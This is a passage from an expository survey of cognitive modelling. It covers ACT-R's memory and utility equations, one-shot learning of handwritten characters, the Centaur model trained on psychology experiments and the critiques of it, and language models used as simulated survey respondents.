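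The activation of a memory i, leaving out random noise, is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is higher if the model has used the memory often or recently. The rest of the equation adds up the support from each item j in the current goal, here "lawyer" and "store". Wⱼ is the share of attention that the item gets, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its association with the memory. An item that appears in many memories has a weaker association with each of them:

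Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

In this model, fanⱼ is the number of studied sentences that contain the item, plus one, and S is a constant that the modellers set at 1.6. Both fans are 2 for the lawyer sentence, so each association has a strength of 1.6 − ln 2, or 0.907. The two words get half the attention each and Bᵢ is 0, which gives

A = 0 + (0.5 × 0.907) + (0.5 × 0.907) = 0.907

The retrieval time is

T = F × e^(−A) = 0.63 × e^(−0.907) = 0.254 seconds

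where F is another constant, which converts activation into seconds. With the fixed times for the other steps, the model answers after 1.084 seconds. People took 1.111 seconds on average for sentences of this kind. The same calculation gives longer times for words with more associations.

| Test sentence | Studied sentences with that character | With that place | Activation | Retrieval time | Predicted answer time | People's average for such sentences |
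|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer is in the store | 1 | 1 | 0.907 | 0.254 s | 1.084 s | 1.111 s |
| The hippie is in the bank | 3 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.441 s | 1.271 s | 1.222 s |
| The hippie is in the park | 3 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.509 s | 1.339 s | 1.357 s |

To keep the demonstration simple, the tutorial forces the model to use each of the competing rules in step 2 in turn. Normally, ACT-R would choose between them by their utility:

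U = PG − C

P is the estimated probability that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost, usually in time. Random noise in the utilities means that the best rule usually wins but not always. Anderson and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button did so 90 per cent of the time, so anyone who wanted to be right as often as possible should always have chosen it. The model has one rule for each button, and with enough experience it would choose the better one with probability

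1 / (1 + e^(−2.25 × (0.9 − 0.1))) = 0.86

where 2.25 is the value of the goal divided by the amount of noise, estimated from people's guesses. People also tend to choose an option about as often as it pays off. Nobody programmed this mistake into the model directly, which makes it more like the fading-memory program than the doctored calculator.

### How well the models fit, and who supplies the rules

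Across all 18 conditions of the 1974 experiment, the response times from the tutorial's model differ from people's by 49 milliseconds on average and correlate with them at 0.864. The modellers chose S and F to get the best fit. The model still gets some details wrong, partly because it treats characters and places alike. It predicts 1.358 seconds for a new sentence whether the character came from three studied sentences and the place from two, or the reverse. People took 1.291 seconds in the first case and 1.471 in the second.

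The equations do better in a later experiment in which people practised recognising the same sentences for ten days. Practice raises Bᵢ, so the model predicts that everyone will speed up and that the difference between high and low fans will shrink without disappearing. Both happened, and Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times. They fitted two numbers here as well, but these only stretch and shift the predicted times, which doesn't affect the correlation.

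The same memory equations can model very different tasks. In *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson describe a simulated sugar factory in which people chose how many workers to employ each day and tried to produce nine tons of sugar. Each day's output depended on the number of workers and the previous day's output. People hit the target on 8 of the first 40 days and 15 of the next 40, although they could not explain afterwards how the factory worked. A model that remembered past days and copied the most similar one hit the target on 9 and 14 days.

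Because its architecture is fixed, ACT-R also makes predictions that later experiments could contradict. Only one rule can fire at a time, so two well-practised tasks may delay each other by up to 50 milliseconds, even if one uses the eyes and hands and the other the ears and voice. A careful study of such pairs found some interference even after long practice. The researchers thought the greatest delay was probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, although their data did not rule out 50.

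But the architecture leaves much of each model for the modeller to write. In the fan experiment, the tutorial's model could have searched for a sentence containing both test words and answered "no" if it found none. All the "no" answers would then have taken equally long, whereas people's times rose with the fan. So the modellers had it search for one word and check the other. Their choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the data. Anderson and colleagues call this "postdiction" and acknowledge that most tests of psychological models, including several of their own, are of this kind.

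Researchers tried to reduce the modeller's role in a simulation of a naval radar operator's job. Sixteen people learned 13 instructions for identifying aircraft, and over 20 short sessions they improved from about 12 identifications to 30, out of a possible 32. The researchers gave the model the same instructions in simplified English, along with general rules for following instructions. With practice, the model combined pairs of rules into faster ones. The interval before one keypress fell from 1.738 seconds to 0.3, and the model's improvement on each part of the task was close to people's. The researchers estimated only two numbers from the data, but they translated the instructions by hand and assumed that the model never forgot them.

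The numbers also vary. F was 0.63 in the tutorial and 0.89 in the ten-day experiment, and Anderson and colleagues count fans without adding one. The equations may fail outside the laboratory. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues point out in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that ACT-R accounts well for fans of one to four, but that little is known about its predictions for the number of associations in real life. If someone knew a thousand facts about the lawyer, the tutorial's settings would give a retrieval time of nearly six seconds for the sentence about the store. Frequent use would shorten this time by raising the activation of familiar facts. A modeller could also shorten it by choosing a larger S, but that would mean adjusting one more number.

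### Learning a letter from one example

ACT-R's modellers usually write down what a person already knows, but Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) built a model that learns a new concept. Their model remains the best argument for building psychological ideas into a machine. They worked with handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, people can recognise other examples, draw their own and pick out its strokes. A standard neural network of the time typically learned from thousands of examples of each character.

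The 2015 model represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program chooses some strokes and how to join them, then adds the wobble of a human hand. The model first learns from 30 alphabets which strokes and joins are common. Given a picture of a new character, it searches for programs that could plausibly have drawn it. To decide whether another picture shows the same character, it estimates how easily the same program could have produced both.

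In a test with 20 unfamiliar characters to choose from, the model made errors 3.3 per cent of the time, people 4.5 per cent and the best neural network in the comparison 8 per cent. Judges trying to tell the model's drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This is human-like performance on several related tasks from a single example. But the model had learned from recordings of people's pen movements as well as from finished pictures, and its knowledge was limited to how characters are drawn. Lake and colleagues add that people use many more relations between strokes than the model does, and can work out from a few examples that the bar across a 7 is optional.

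*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* turned this approach into a general programme. It called for machines that have infants' understanding of objects and other people, build new concepts by recombining old ones (compositionality), and use earlier learning to speed up later learning (learning to learn). It also called for fast, habitual responses to replace some slow reasoning. It did not require engineers to program all this in by hand, and it predicted that future neural networks would learn some of it.

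The paper's main example of what networks lacked came from Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN played for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with two hours' practice. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert for two minutes and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes. People could also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a little, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

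Later networks closed some of these gaps. In 2019 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed progress on the characters and found that networks had become much better at recognising new ones, although researchers had often made the test easier. Networks had improved less at drawing characters and finding their parts, and none could do everything the 2015 model could. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set that included Frostbite, but it needed far more practice than DQN. A year later EfficientZero reached human scores on a typical game after two hours of play, though not on Frostbite.

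Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) then trained an ordinary neural network on thousands of small puzzles with made-up words. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", the network had to work out that "dax fep" meant three red circles. It became about as accurate as people on new puzzles and made some of the same mistakes. Suitable training produced a form of compositionality that nobody built into the network, but it did not carry over to kinds of puzzle missing from the training. Programs based on language models can also now accept a new goal in plain words. These results suggest that engineers can often replace built-in psychology with more practice or well-chosen training. But a machine that needs a thousand hours to learn what a person learns in twenty minutes does not learn the way people do, even if it reaches human-level performance.

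### What the models leave out

Some researchers hope to run experiments on simulated people in simulated surroundings. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue in *Virtually Impossible* that we could not learn much about real people this way, because the simulated ones would differ from them in too many ways. They compare such simulations to a program that draws a pocket watch with its hands turning at the right speeds. The drawing keeps time, but it doesn't stop if nobody winds it, and it can't show what would happen if someone tightened the spring. How much a missing part matters depends on whether the aim is to match human abilities, human behaviour or the mechanism behind them.

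ACT-R has no wants of its own. The modeller gives it a goal and chooses G, the goal's value. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about naming parts of programs after the mental abilities they are supposed to have. McDermott suggested that anyone who had called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Without the label "value", G is a number that makes some rules more likely to fire, and it doesn't represent hunger, boredom or pride.

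Adding real motives is difficult because, as Kugele and colleagues point out, nobody knows exactly which drives people are born with, and modern life makes them hard to observe. They would start with simple artificial creatures that have to survive in simple worlds and gradually make both more complex, though they accept that this might never lead to anything human-like. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotion, but her evidence comes from people. Programs that nobody designed to have feelings already beat the best Go players and write useful software. A lack of motives therefore doesn't prevent human-level performance on tasks that someone else sets, but it does prevent a program from behaving like a person over weeks or months, when much depends on what a person feels like doing, and from fully matching the mechanisms of the human mind.

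The body is hard to add to these models because so much of it affects thought. ACT-R's standard model of vision takes 85 milliseconds to read a word, wherever it is on the screen, and includes no theory of how people recognize a word from the light on their retinas. Kugele and colleagues note that human skin has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching, and that watching a speaker's lips can change what a listener hears. They also cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom thought simulators were too unrealistic, in some cases even for testing robots.

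This blocks human-level performance in physical jobs. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found it easier to program adult performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Keyboard work is less affected, although a program that typed like a person would still have to simulate fatigue. Many of the researchers Mitchell cites believe that even abstract ideas depend on bodily experience. If they are right, a program without a body could do a bookkeeper's sums, and perhaps make the same mistakes, but not through the same mental process.

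The fan model also has no childhood, since it starts out able to read. Mitchell recommends Turing's plan of educating a child-machine, but says that nobody yet knows how to give a machine an infant's basic understanding of space, time and other people. Psychologists find it hard to tell which parts of that understanding are innate. Even if they knew, the machine would need something like a child's years of experience. Engineers who only want human-level ability can avoid the problem by training a machine in ways that no child could endure. The problem remains for a school that wants to predict what its pupils will misunderstand, and for anyone who wants a machine to learn by the same mechanism as a child.

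A model of one mind can easily miss the effects of culture. Kugele and colleagues cite evidence that people from individualist cultures look more at the main object in a scene, while people from collectivist cultures look more at the background. Most psychology experiments use people from rich Western countries, often students, so a model that fits the results may not fit anyone else. People also rely on institutions. A judge reaches a verdict with the help of laws, precedents, lawyers and a jury, and a simulated judge would need simulated versions of these. This is a serious obstacle to human-like behaviour in a virtual world, and to copying any mechanism that extends beyond one person's mind. It matters less for a surrogate working in a real court, because it could read the real laws and listen to the real lawyers. It also doesn't prevent human-level performance if the machine can learn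 the rules its work requires.

Lack of common sense, by contrast, directly held machines back from human-level performance. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from rules written by specialists. Mitchell explains that these often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on everyday knowledge that they didn't know they were using. The Cyc project has been writing such knowledge down since 1984. Kugele and colleagues report that it has more than 25 million statements and has taken over 4 million hours of work, or roughly 2,000 years for one full-time employee. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, so the lack of it is now mainly an obstacle to building a mind by hand. A machine whose common sense fails is neither as capable as a person nor human-like, and even one whose common sense works may be using a different mechanism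 from a person's.

Differences between people matter most for copying a particular person and less for reproducing human-like behaviour. They are no obstacle to human-level performance, because one competent machine is enough. ACT-R can represent some of these differences by changing a number. In 2000, Marsha Lovett and colleagues used one memory task to estimate the total attention each participant could divide among cues, then used that estimate to predict the same person's results on another task. This goes beyond fitting an average, but it still describes each person with a single number. Kugele and colleagues list many other differences, including habits, traumas, contradictory beliefs and the stories people tell about their own lives. A modeller who wanted to copy a particular person would have to discover all of these and write them in by hand.

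## Models trained on people's choices in experiments

Researchers who write a model of the mind by hand have to know what to put in it. They can avoid this by training a program on records of people's behaviour, if they have enough of them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to do this across much of psychology. The model, Centaur, reads a description of an experiment in ordinary language and predicts what a participant will choose. Its 40 creators include Griffiths and Peterson, who had earlier trained networks on choices between gambles. They present Centaur as a first step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell wanted. Several other groups have since tested it, and some of them doubt that it has much to do with how people think.

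### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights that Meta had trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To make it predict participants' choices instead, they compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments written as text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, but some test memory or planning.

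Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants plant trees in two gardens and have to learn which kind grows best in each. The transcript begins with the instructions, which include pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. Then, for each tree in order, it lists the garden, the tree's leafiness and branchiness as numbers, the key the person pressed and the resulting points. Double angle brackets mark every key press. Most of the experiments take this form, so the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* advises anyone using Centaur to describe a new experiment in terms of button presses.

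During training, the model read the transcripts and gave a probability to each response a person might make next. Training raised the probability of what the person actually did, and ignored how well the model predicted the rest of the text. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to its layers:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output and W is its table of original weights. L₁ and L₂ are the new weights, and α scales the correction. The method saves much work because L₁ and L₂ are far smaller than W. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. L₁, with 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂, with 8 rows and 8,000 columns, together contain only 128,000.

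The new weights amounted to 0.15 per cent of Llama's. Training took about five days on a single AI chip. It went through the data only once, because longer training made the model learn peculiarities of the training data not found elsewhere. Most of Centaur's abilities therefore come from the text Meta used to train Llama, and training on the experiments only adjusted them.

### Predicting new people and new experiments

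Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the choices of the rest, the held-out data. They scored it by its loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.69 for an even guess between two options.

Calculating exp(−loss) converts an average loss into a kind of average probability. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90 and 40 per cent to two responses that people made. The losses are 0.105 and 0.916, with an average of 0.511, and exp(−0.511) is 0.60, or 60 per cent. This is below the ordinary average of 65 per cent because the loss rises steeply as the probability given to the actual response falls. It also differs from accuracy, because a model could favour the option the person chose every time while giving it a probability of only 60 per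 cent.

The table gives the reported losses, with the average probabilities they imply in brackets.

| Test | What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | The people | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Magic carpets in place of spaceships | The cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
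| Three options in place of two | The structure of the task | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | The whole domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

For new people in experiments it had been trained on, Centaur gave the choice they actually made an average probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the established models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. An advantage of seven percentage points is modest for predicting a person's next choice, but over a hundred choices Centaur would typically give the full sequence a probability hundreds of thousands of times higher than the established models would.

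The comparison may overstate Centaur's advantage. Binz and colleagues gave each established model one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then predict that person's other choices. Centaur can make a similar adjustment by itself, because its prompt contains everything the person has done so far. If someone has been cautious for fifty trials, Centaur can predict more caution, whereas a model with the same caution setting for everybody cannot. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to the individual rather than from a better account of people in general.

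The tests on new experiments also need careful interpretation. In the three-option task, the established model used parameters from a two-option task, and its 38 per cent was hardly better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Centaur's lead over Llama is therefore better evidence that something useful carried over from training than its lead over the established model. However, Psych-101 did contain other tasks with more than three options, so the change in structure was modest.

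Centaur again beat Llama at predicting people's responses to logical reasoning problems, but neither did well. The problems were based on a law-school admission test that offers five answers to each question. If the experiment kept that format, even guessing would have given the actual responses an average probability of 20 per cent. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted people's responses well in six other experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games.

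Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to predict nearly four million response times. According to Hick's law, a finding from the 1950s, people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain which response to make. The researchers therefore based their predictions on Centaur's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the possible responses. Their statistical model accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's uncertainty and 77 per cent using the cognitive models'. These percentages include differences between groups in the data (some people may be faster than others), so Centaur's uncertainty explains only part of the 87 per cent.

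### Comparison with brain recordings

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on people's choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like a brain's. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a planning game. They looked for a weighted sum of Centaur's activity that matched the activity in a region of the person's brain at each point in the game. They fitted the weights on two parts of the session and tested them on a third part. Centaur's activity consistently predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than the variables in a conventional cognitive model.

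A second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlations averaged 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a margin of error that almost reached zero, and no single layer showed a reliable difference. The comparison was mainly meant to check that training on experiments had not made the model worse at matching brain activity during reading, and the result is good enough for that purpose.

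The result from the planning game is stronger, but a good match between model and brain doesn't mean that both use the same procedure. A reward for one choice affects activity in many parts of the brain, and a model that predicts the next choice well must also track that reward. A weighted sum can pick out this shared information even if the two systems use it very differently. Centaur also gives the weighted sum far more numbers to draw on than a conventional cognitive model, which may have only a few variables.

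### Letting the model play by itself

In most of these tests, Centaur was given a real person's earlier choices and predicted the next one. A surrogate human would have to make all the choices itself. Namazova and colleagues use a game with two options to show why this is harder. One option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. Suppose a person chooses the first option for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses the second for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts the person's previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays the game itself, it repeats its first choice in every round, even after the odds swap.

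Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play some games by itself. In the horizon task, where people choose repeatedly between two options that pay different amounts, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also explored less familiar options about as much as people did.

In the two-step task, people choose between two spaceships to reach a planet with treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other ship's. If a rare detour leads to treasure, a person who repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while one who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan and some do both. Separate runs of Centaur showed a similar mixture.

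Binz and colleagues also used an experiment in which participants predicted what other people, or an artificial player, would do in economic games. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent of the time about the artificial player. The human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict. The 64 per cent figure comes from this one experiment, but Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's best accuracy across a series of psychology experiments.

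Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results. In the game where the options swap, Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all. Llama switched more clearly but was worse at predicting choices one at a time. The choices in this comparison came from a simple learning model, not from people, but people normally switch within several rounds.

They also ran the horizon task again. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this difference, even though the task was in its training data. The earlier result about average earnings could still be right, since a player can earn a normal total without exploring at the normal times. The earlier finding that Centaur explores about as much as people is harder to reconcile with this, and the two groups measured exploration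 differently.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. Namazova and colleagues object that Centaur doesn't yet produce the right behaviour reliably. They would accept a simulated participant that explained nothing about the mind, just as chemists accept AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

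### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur tasks that expose the limits of human minds. O'Grady (2025) covered their tests for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. A passage from the article, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. With the right prompt, it also gave response times of one millisecond, far too fast for anyone to see a signal and press a key.

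Centaur can remember a list of 256 digits because a language model can look back at any part of its prompt. It has nothing like the fading memory that makes a person forget a carried digit when adding, or the activation that determines what ACT-R can retrieve. Training taught it to imitate the effects of human limits in particular experiments, much as the doctored calculator imitated addition errors, so those effects can disappear in an unfamiliar task.

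Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". A test of memory for digits can be described in language, so this failure counts directly against the claim. The failure matters less to someone who only wants to predict choices in experiments like those in Psych-101.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) describes Psych-101 as a valuable resource but makes three objections to Centaur. Its builders did not put it through severe tests, so nobody knows whether it shows many of the effects that matter most to psychological theory. Because it lacks basic human constraints, simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in ways no person would. Even if it behaved like a person in such tests, psychologists might learn nothing from it about why people behave as they do.

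### Removing the instructions

Centaur might also be predicting choices without relying much on the task. If someone has pressed J, J, J, I, J, a model could do well by guessing J again, whatever the buttons mean. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed information from the prompts in four experiments and found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy.

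Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the established cognitive models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. A model that followed that order would have predicted people's choices very badly. When they left only the sequence of key presses, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand instructions. But it did best on every task with the full prompt, so it was using some of what they had removed.

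The order to choose J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant, and the rest of the prompt described someone who often pressed another key. A human reader of that record would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. Removing the instructions still leaves clues, because a reader can work out much of the garden task from the trees and the points. The test with only key presses is harder to dismiss. It also counts against the established models if a list of someone's earlier choices can predict the next one better than a theory of the task can.

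Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the approach but enough to "shift the burden of proof". Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published the article.

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a much broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101. With eight of these models and 27 experiments, they removed information from the prompts in stages and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. The last column of the table applies their averages to a choice between two options, where a model gives the option people chose an average probability of 64 per cent.

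| What the prompt contained | Advantage over guessing that remained | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 64% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% | 62% |
| The usual layout and the person's choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of details | −12% | 49% |
| The person's choices and a list of possible responses | −26% | 47% |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But without the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice, the models did worse than guessing, because they made confident predictions that were wrong. In most of these experiments, the models could not reach their usual accuracy from earlier choices alone, though a model trained only on sequences of choices might do better. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut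 explanation, although Oh and Gobet tested smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

They also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent, so their order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, people chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. Each offer depended on their previous answer, so shuffling should change the predictions, and it did.

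### Smaller models and a larger dataset

Centaur's size mattered little for predicting choices in familiar experiments. A model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, given a large enough correction to its weights, matched a copy of Centaur that Oh and Gobet had trained. In one comparison of eight models, the average probability each model gave to the choices of new people in familiar experiments was between 58 and 60 per cent. More data of the same kind brought steadily smaller gains. The models may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict in these experiments, or to the limit of this way of training.

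On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 36 and 45 per cent, with larger models doing better. A language model with no training on people's choices scored 42 per cent, and only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 trained models scored higher. A small model can therefore look like an excellent account of human behaviour until it is tested on an experiment outside its training data.

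*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101 and the source of the new experiments. Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and includes more children and more people from outside Western countries than Psych-101. The paper tests whether Centaur's training carries over to new tasks, though it does not answer the critics point by point. Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did, but the improvement was fairly small, averaging 0.28 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10.

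Binz and colleagues also used the dataset to test whether language models can predict particular people. They added facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompts of several models, and the predictions hardly changed. No participant appears in more than one experiment, which also limits the data's usefulness for copying an individual. Oh and Gobet, who cite *Not Even Wrong* (2025) on this point, argue that researchers need to follow the same people across many tasks to find out how predictable a person is.

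### From prediction to theory

Bowers's last objection would still apply with better data, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Even a perfect predictor might work quite differently from a person. Bowers thinks Centaur's inner workings are too unlike ours to tell us much about human cognition, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly notes that, in the spaceship game, Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and repeating but has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to lead.

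Oh and Gobet accept that such models are not theories, and suggest using them to find out how much a theory leaves unexplained. If the best theory of a task gives people's choices an average probability of 57 per cent and Centaur gives them 64 per cent, the theory must be missing some predictable pattern in those choices. If both give 64 per cent, the theory may have little left to explain, although Centaur could be missing something too. Oh and Gobet would trust this comparison only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

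Binz and colleagues tried to use Centaur in this way to improve a theory. They chose an experiment in which people compared two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. The original study had considered three strategies: count the positive ratings, follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product, or add up the ratings, giving more weight to more reliable experts.

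Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, and asked it to explain people's choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted better than the three original strategies. It scored 181.7 on a measure that penalizes extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better. But Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices had a pattern that the rule did not capture.

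To find it, the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Suppose the best expert likes only product A, and the second and third experts like only product B. Counting favours B by two to one, and there is no tie to break, yet some people choose A. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with an average of the two strategies:

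score = σ × (score from following the best expert) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that they fitted to each person. Following the best expert gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.75. Counting gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The weighted average is always 1 for A and 2 − 1.25σ for B, so a person with a σ above 0.8 will tend to choose A. The new rule scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can read it. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have since extended the method by refining a readable model step by step until it predicts almost as well as Centaur.

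This is a useful result, and the original experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a separate network. But the researchers revised the rule after looking at some of the choices they later used to score it, so it still needs a test on new people. They also conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than weighing all the ratings, but the rule's fit to the choices cannot show this. Averaging the two strategies gives the experts weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ, so the new rule is also a weighted sum of all the ratings. It may have beaten the original weighted strategy only because that one used the same fixed weights for everyone. Someone who combines two shortcuts and someone who weighs every rating could make identical choices. Recording which ratings people look at might help to tell them apart, because a person following the best expert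 can often stop after the first.

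## Language models used in place of human participants

Centaur learned to predict people's choices in experiments from more than ten million recorded choices. Many researchers and market-research firms use ordinary language models without this extra training. They describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer a question, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people. The answers are together called a silicon sample. A silicon sample costs far less than a brain map or a hand-written theory of the mind and, if it works, needs no new science.

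### From a description to a pooled answer

Suppose a government wants to know what Americans would think of a new fuel tax. A researcher could make a silicon sample of 1,000 people as follows:

1. Write 1,000 descriptions that match the population in age, sex, income, region and politics. Copying the facts from people who took a real survey avoids unlikely combinations.
2. Put each description in a prompt with the question and the possible answers. One prompt might describe a married woman of 52 in Ohio who votes Republican and goes to church every week, and ask for her rating of the tax from 0 to 10.
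3. Run each prompt in a fresh session, so that one simulated person's answer can't influence the next.
4. Pool the answers as a pollster would, into an average, a set of percentages or a comparison between groups.

To simulate an experiment, the researcher shows half of the simulated people one text and half another, then subtracts one group's average response from the other's. Most studies use similarly simple prompts, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a defense of the approach by Jacy Anthis and colleagues. Others give the model more information. *S2-MAS* (2026), a system for simulating whole societies, uses 36 facts about each household. The prompt in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) includes a person's earlier questionnaire answers and an instruction to reply as "this specific person would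 likely think, feel, and respond".

The idea of using language models in place of human participants became popular in 2023. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had taken part in American surveys, and found that its answers often resembled those of the groups described. They argued that a language model can reproduce the opinions of many different groups if it is given a good description of each. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgements of 464 situations correlated at 0.95 with people's average judgements, and asked whether language models could replace human participants. Both results mainly concerned groups, so they didn't show how well a model could predict any one person's answers.

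### Averages, spread and individuals

A silicon sample can match people's average answer without matching how much they disagree. Even when it matches both, it can assign answers to the wrong people. In this invented example, four people in a city and four in a village rate a fuel tax from 0 to 10, and two models predict their ratings.

| Person | Real rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
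| City 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| City 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| City 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| City 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Village 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Village 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Village 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Village 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Both models get the average ratings exactly right, at 6 for the city and 4 for the village. Model A gives everyone in the same place the same rating. A government relying on it would conclude that half of these people rate the tax above 5, when only three of the eight do. Model B gets that number right because its ratings have the correct spread, but it assigns them to the wrong people.

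Both models use only one fact about each person, which is where they live. Model A's predictions are off by 2 points on average and Model B's by 3, so adding realistic variety made the individual predictions worse. Across all eight people, Model A's ratings also correlate with the real ones at 0.41, but only because the city and the village differ. To show that a model can predict differences between people in the same group, researchers therefore have to compare it with one that uses only group membership.

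### Predicting the results of experiments

The largest test of how well models predict average responses comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, and it did at least as well as human forecasters.

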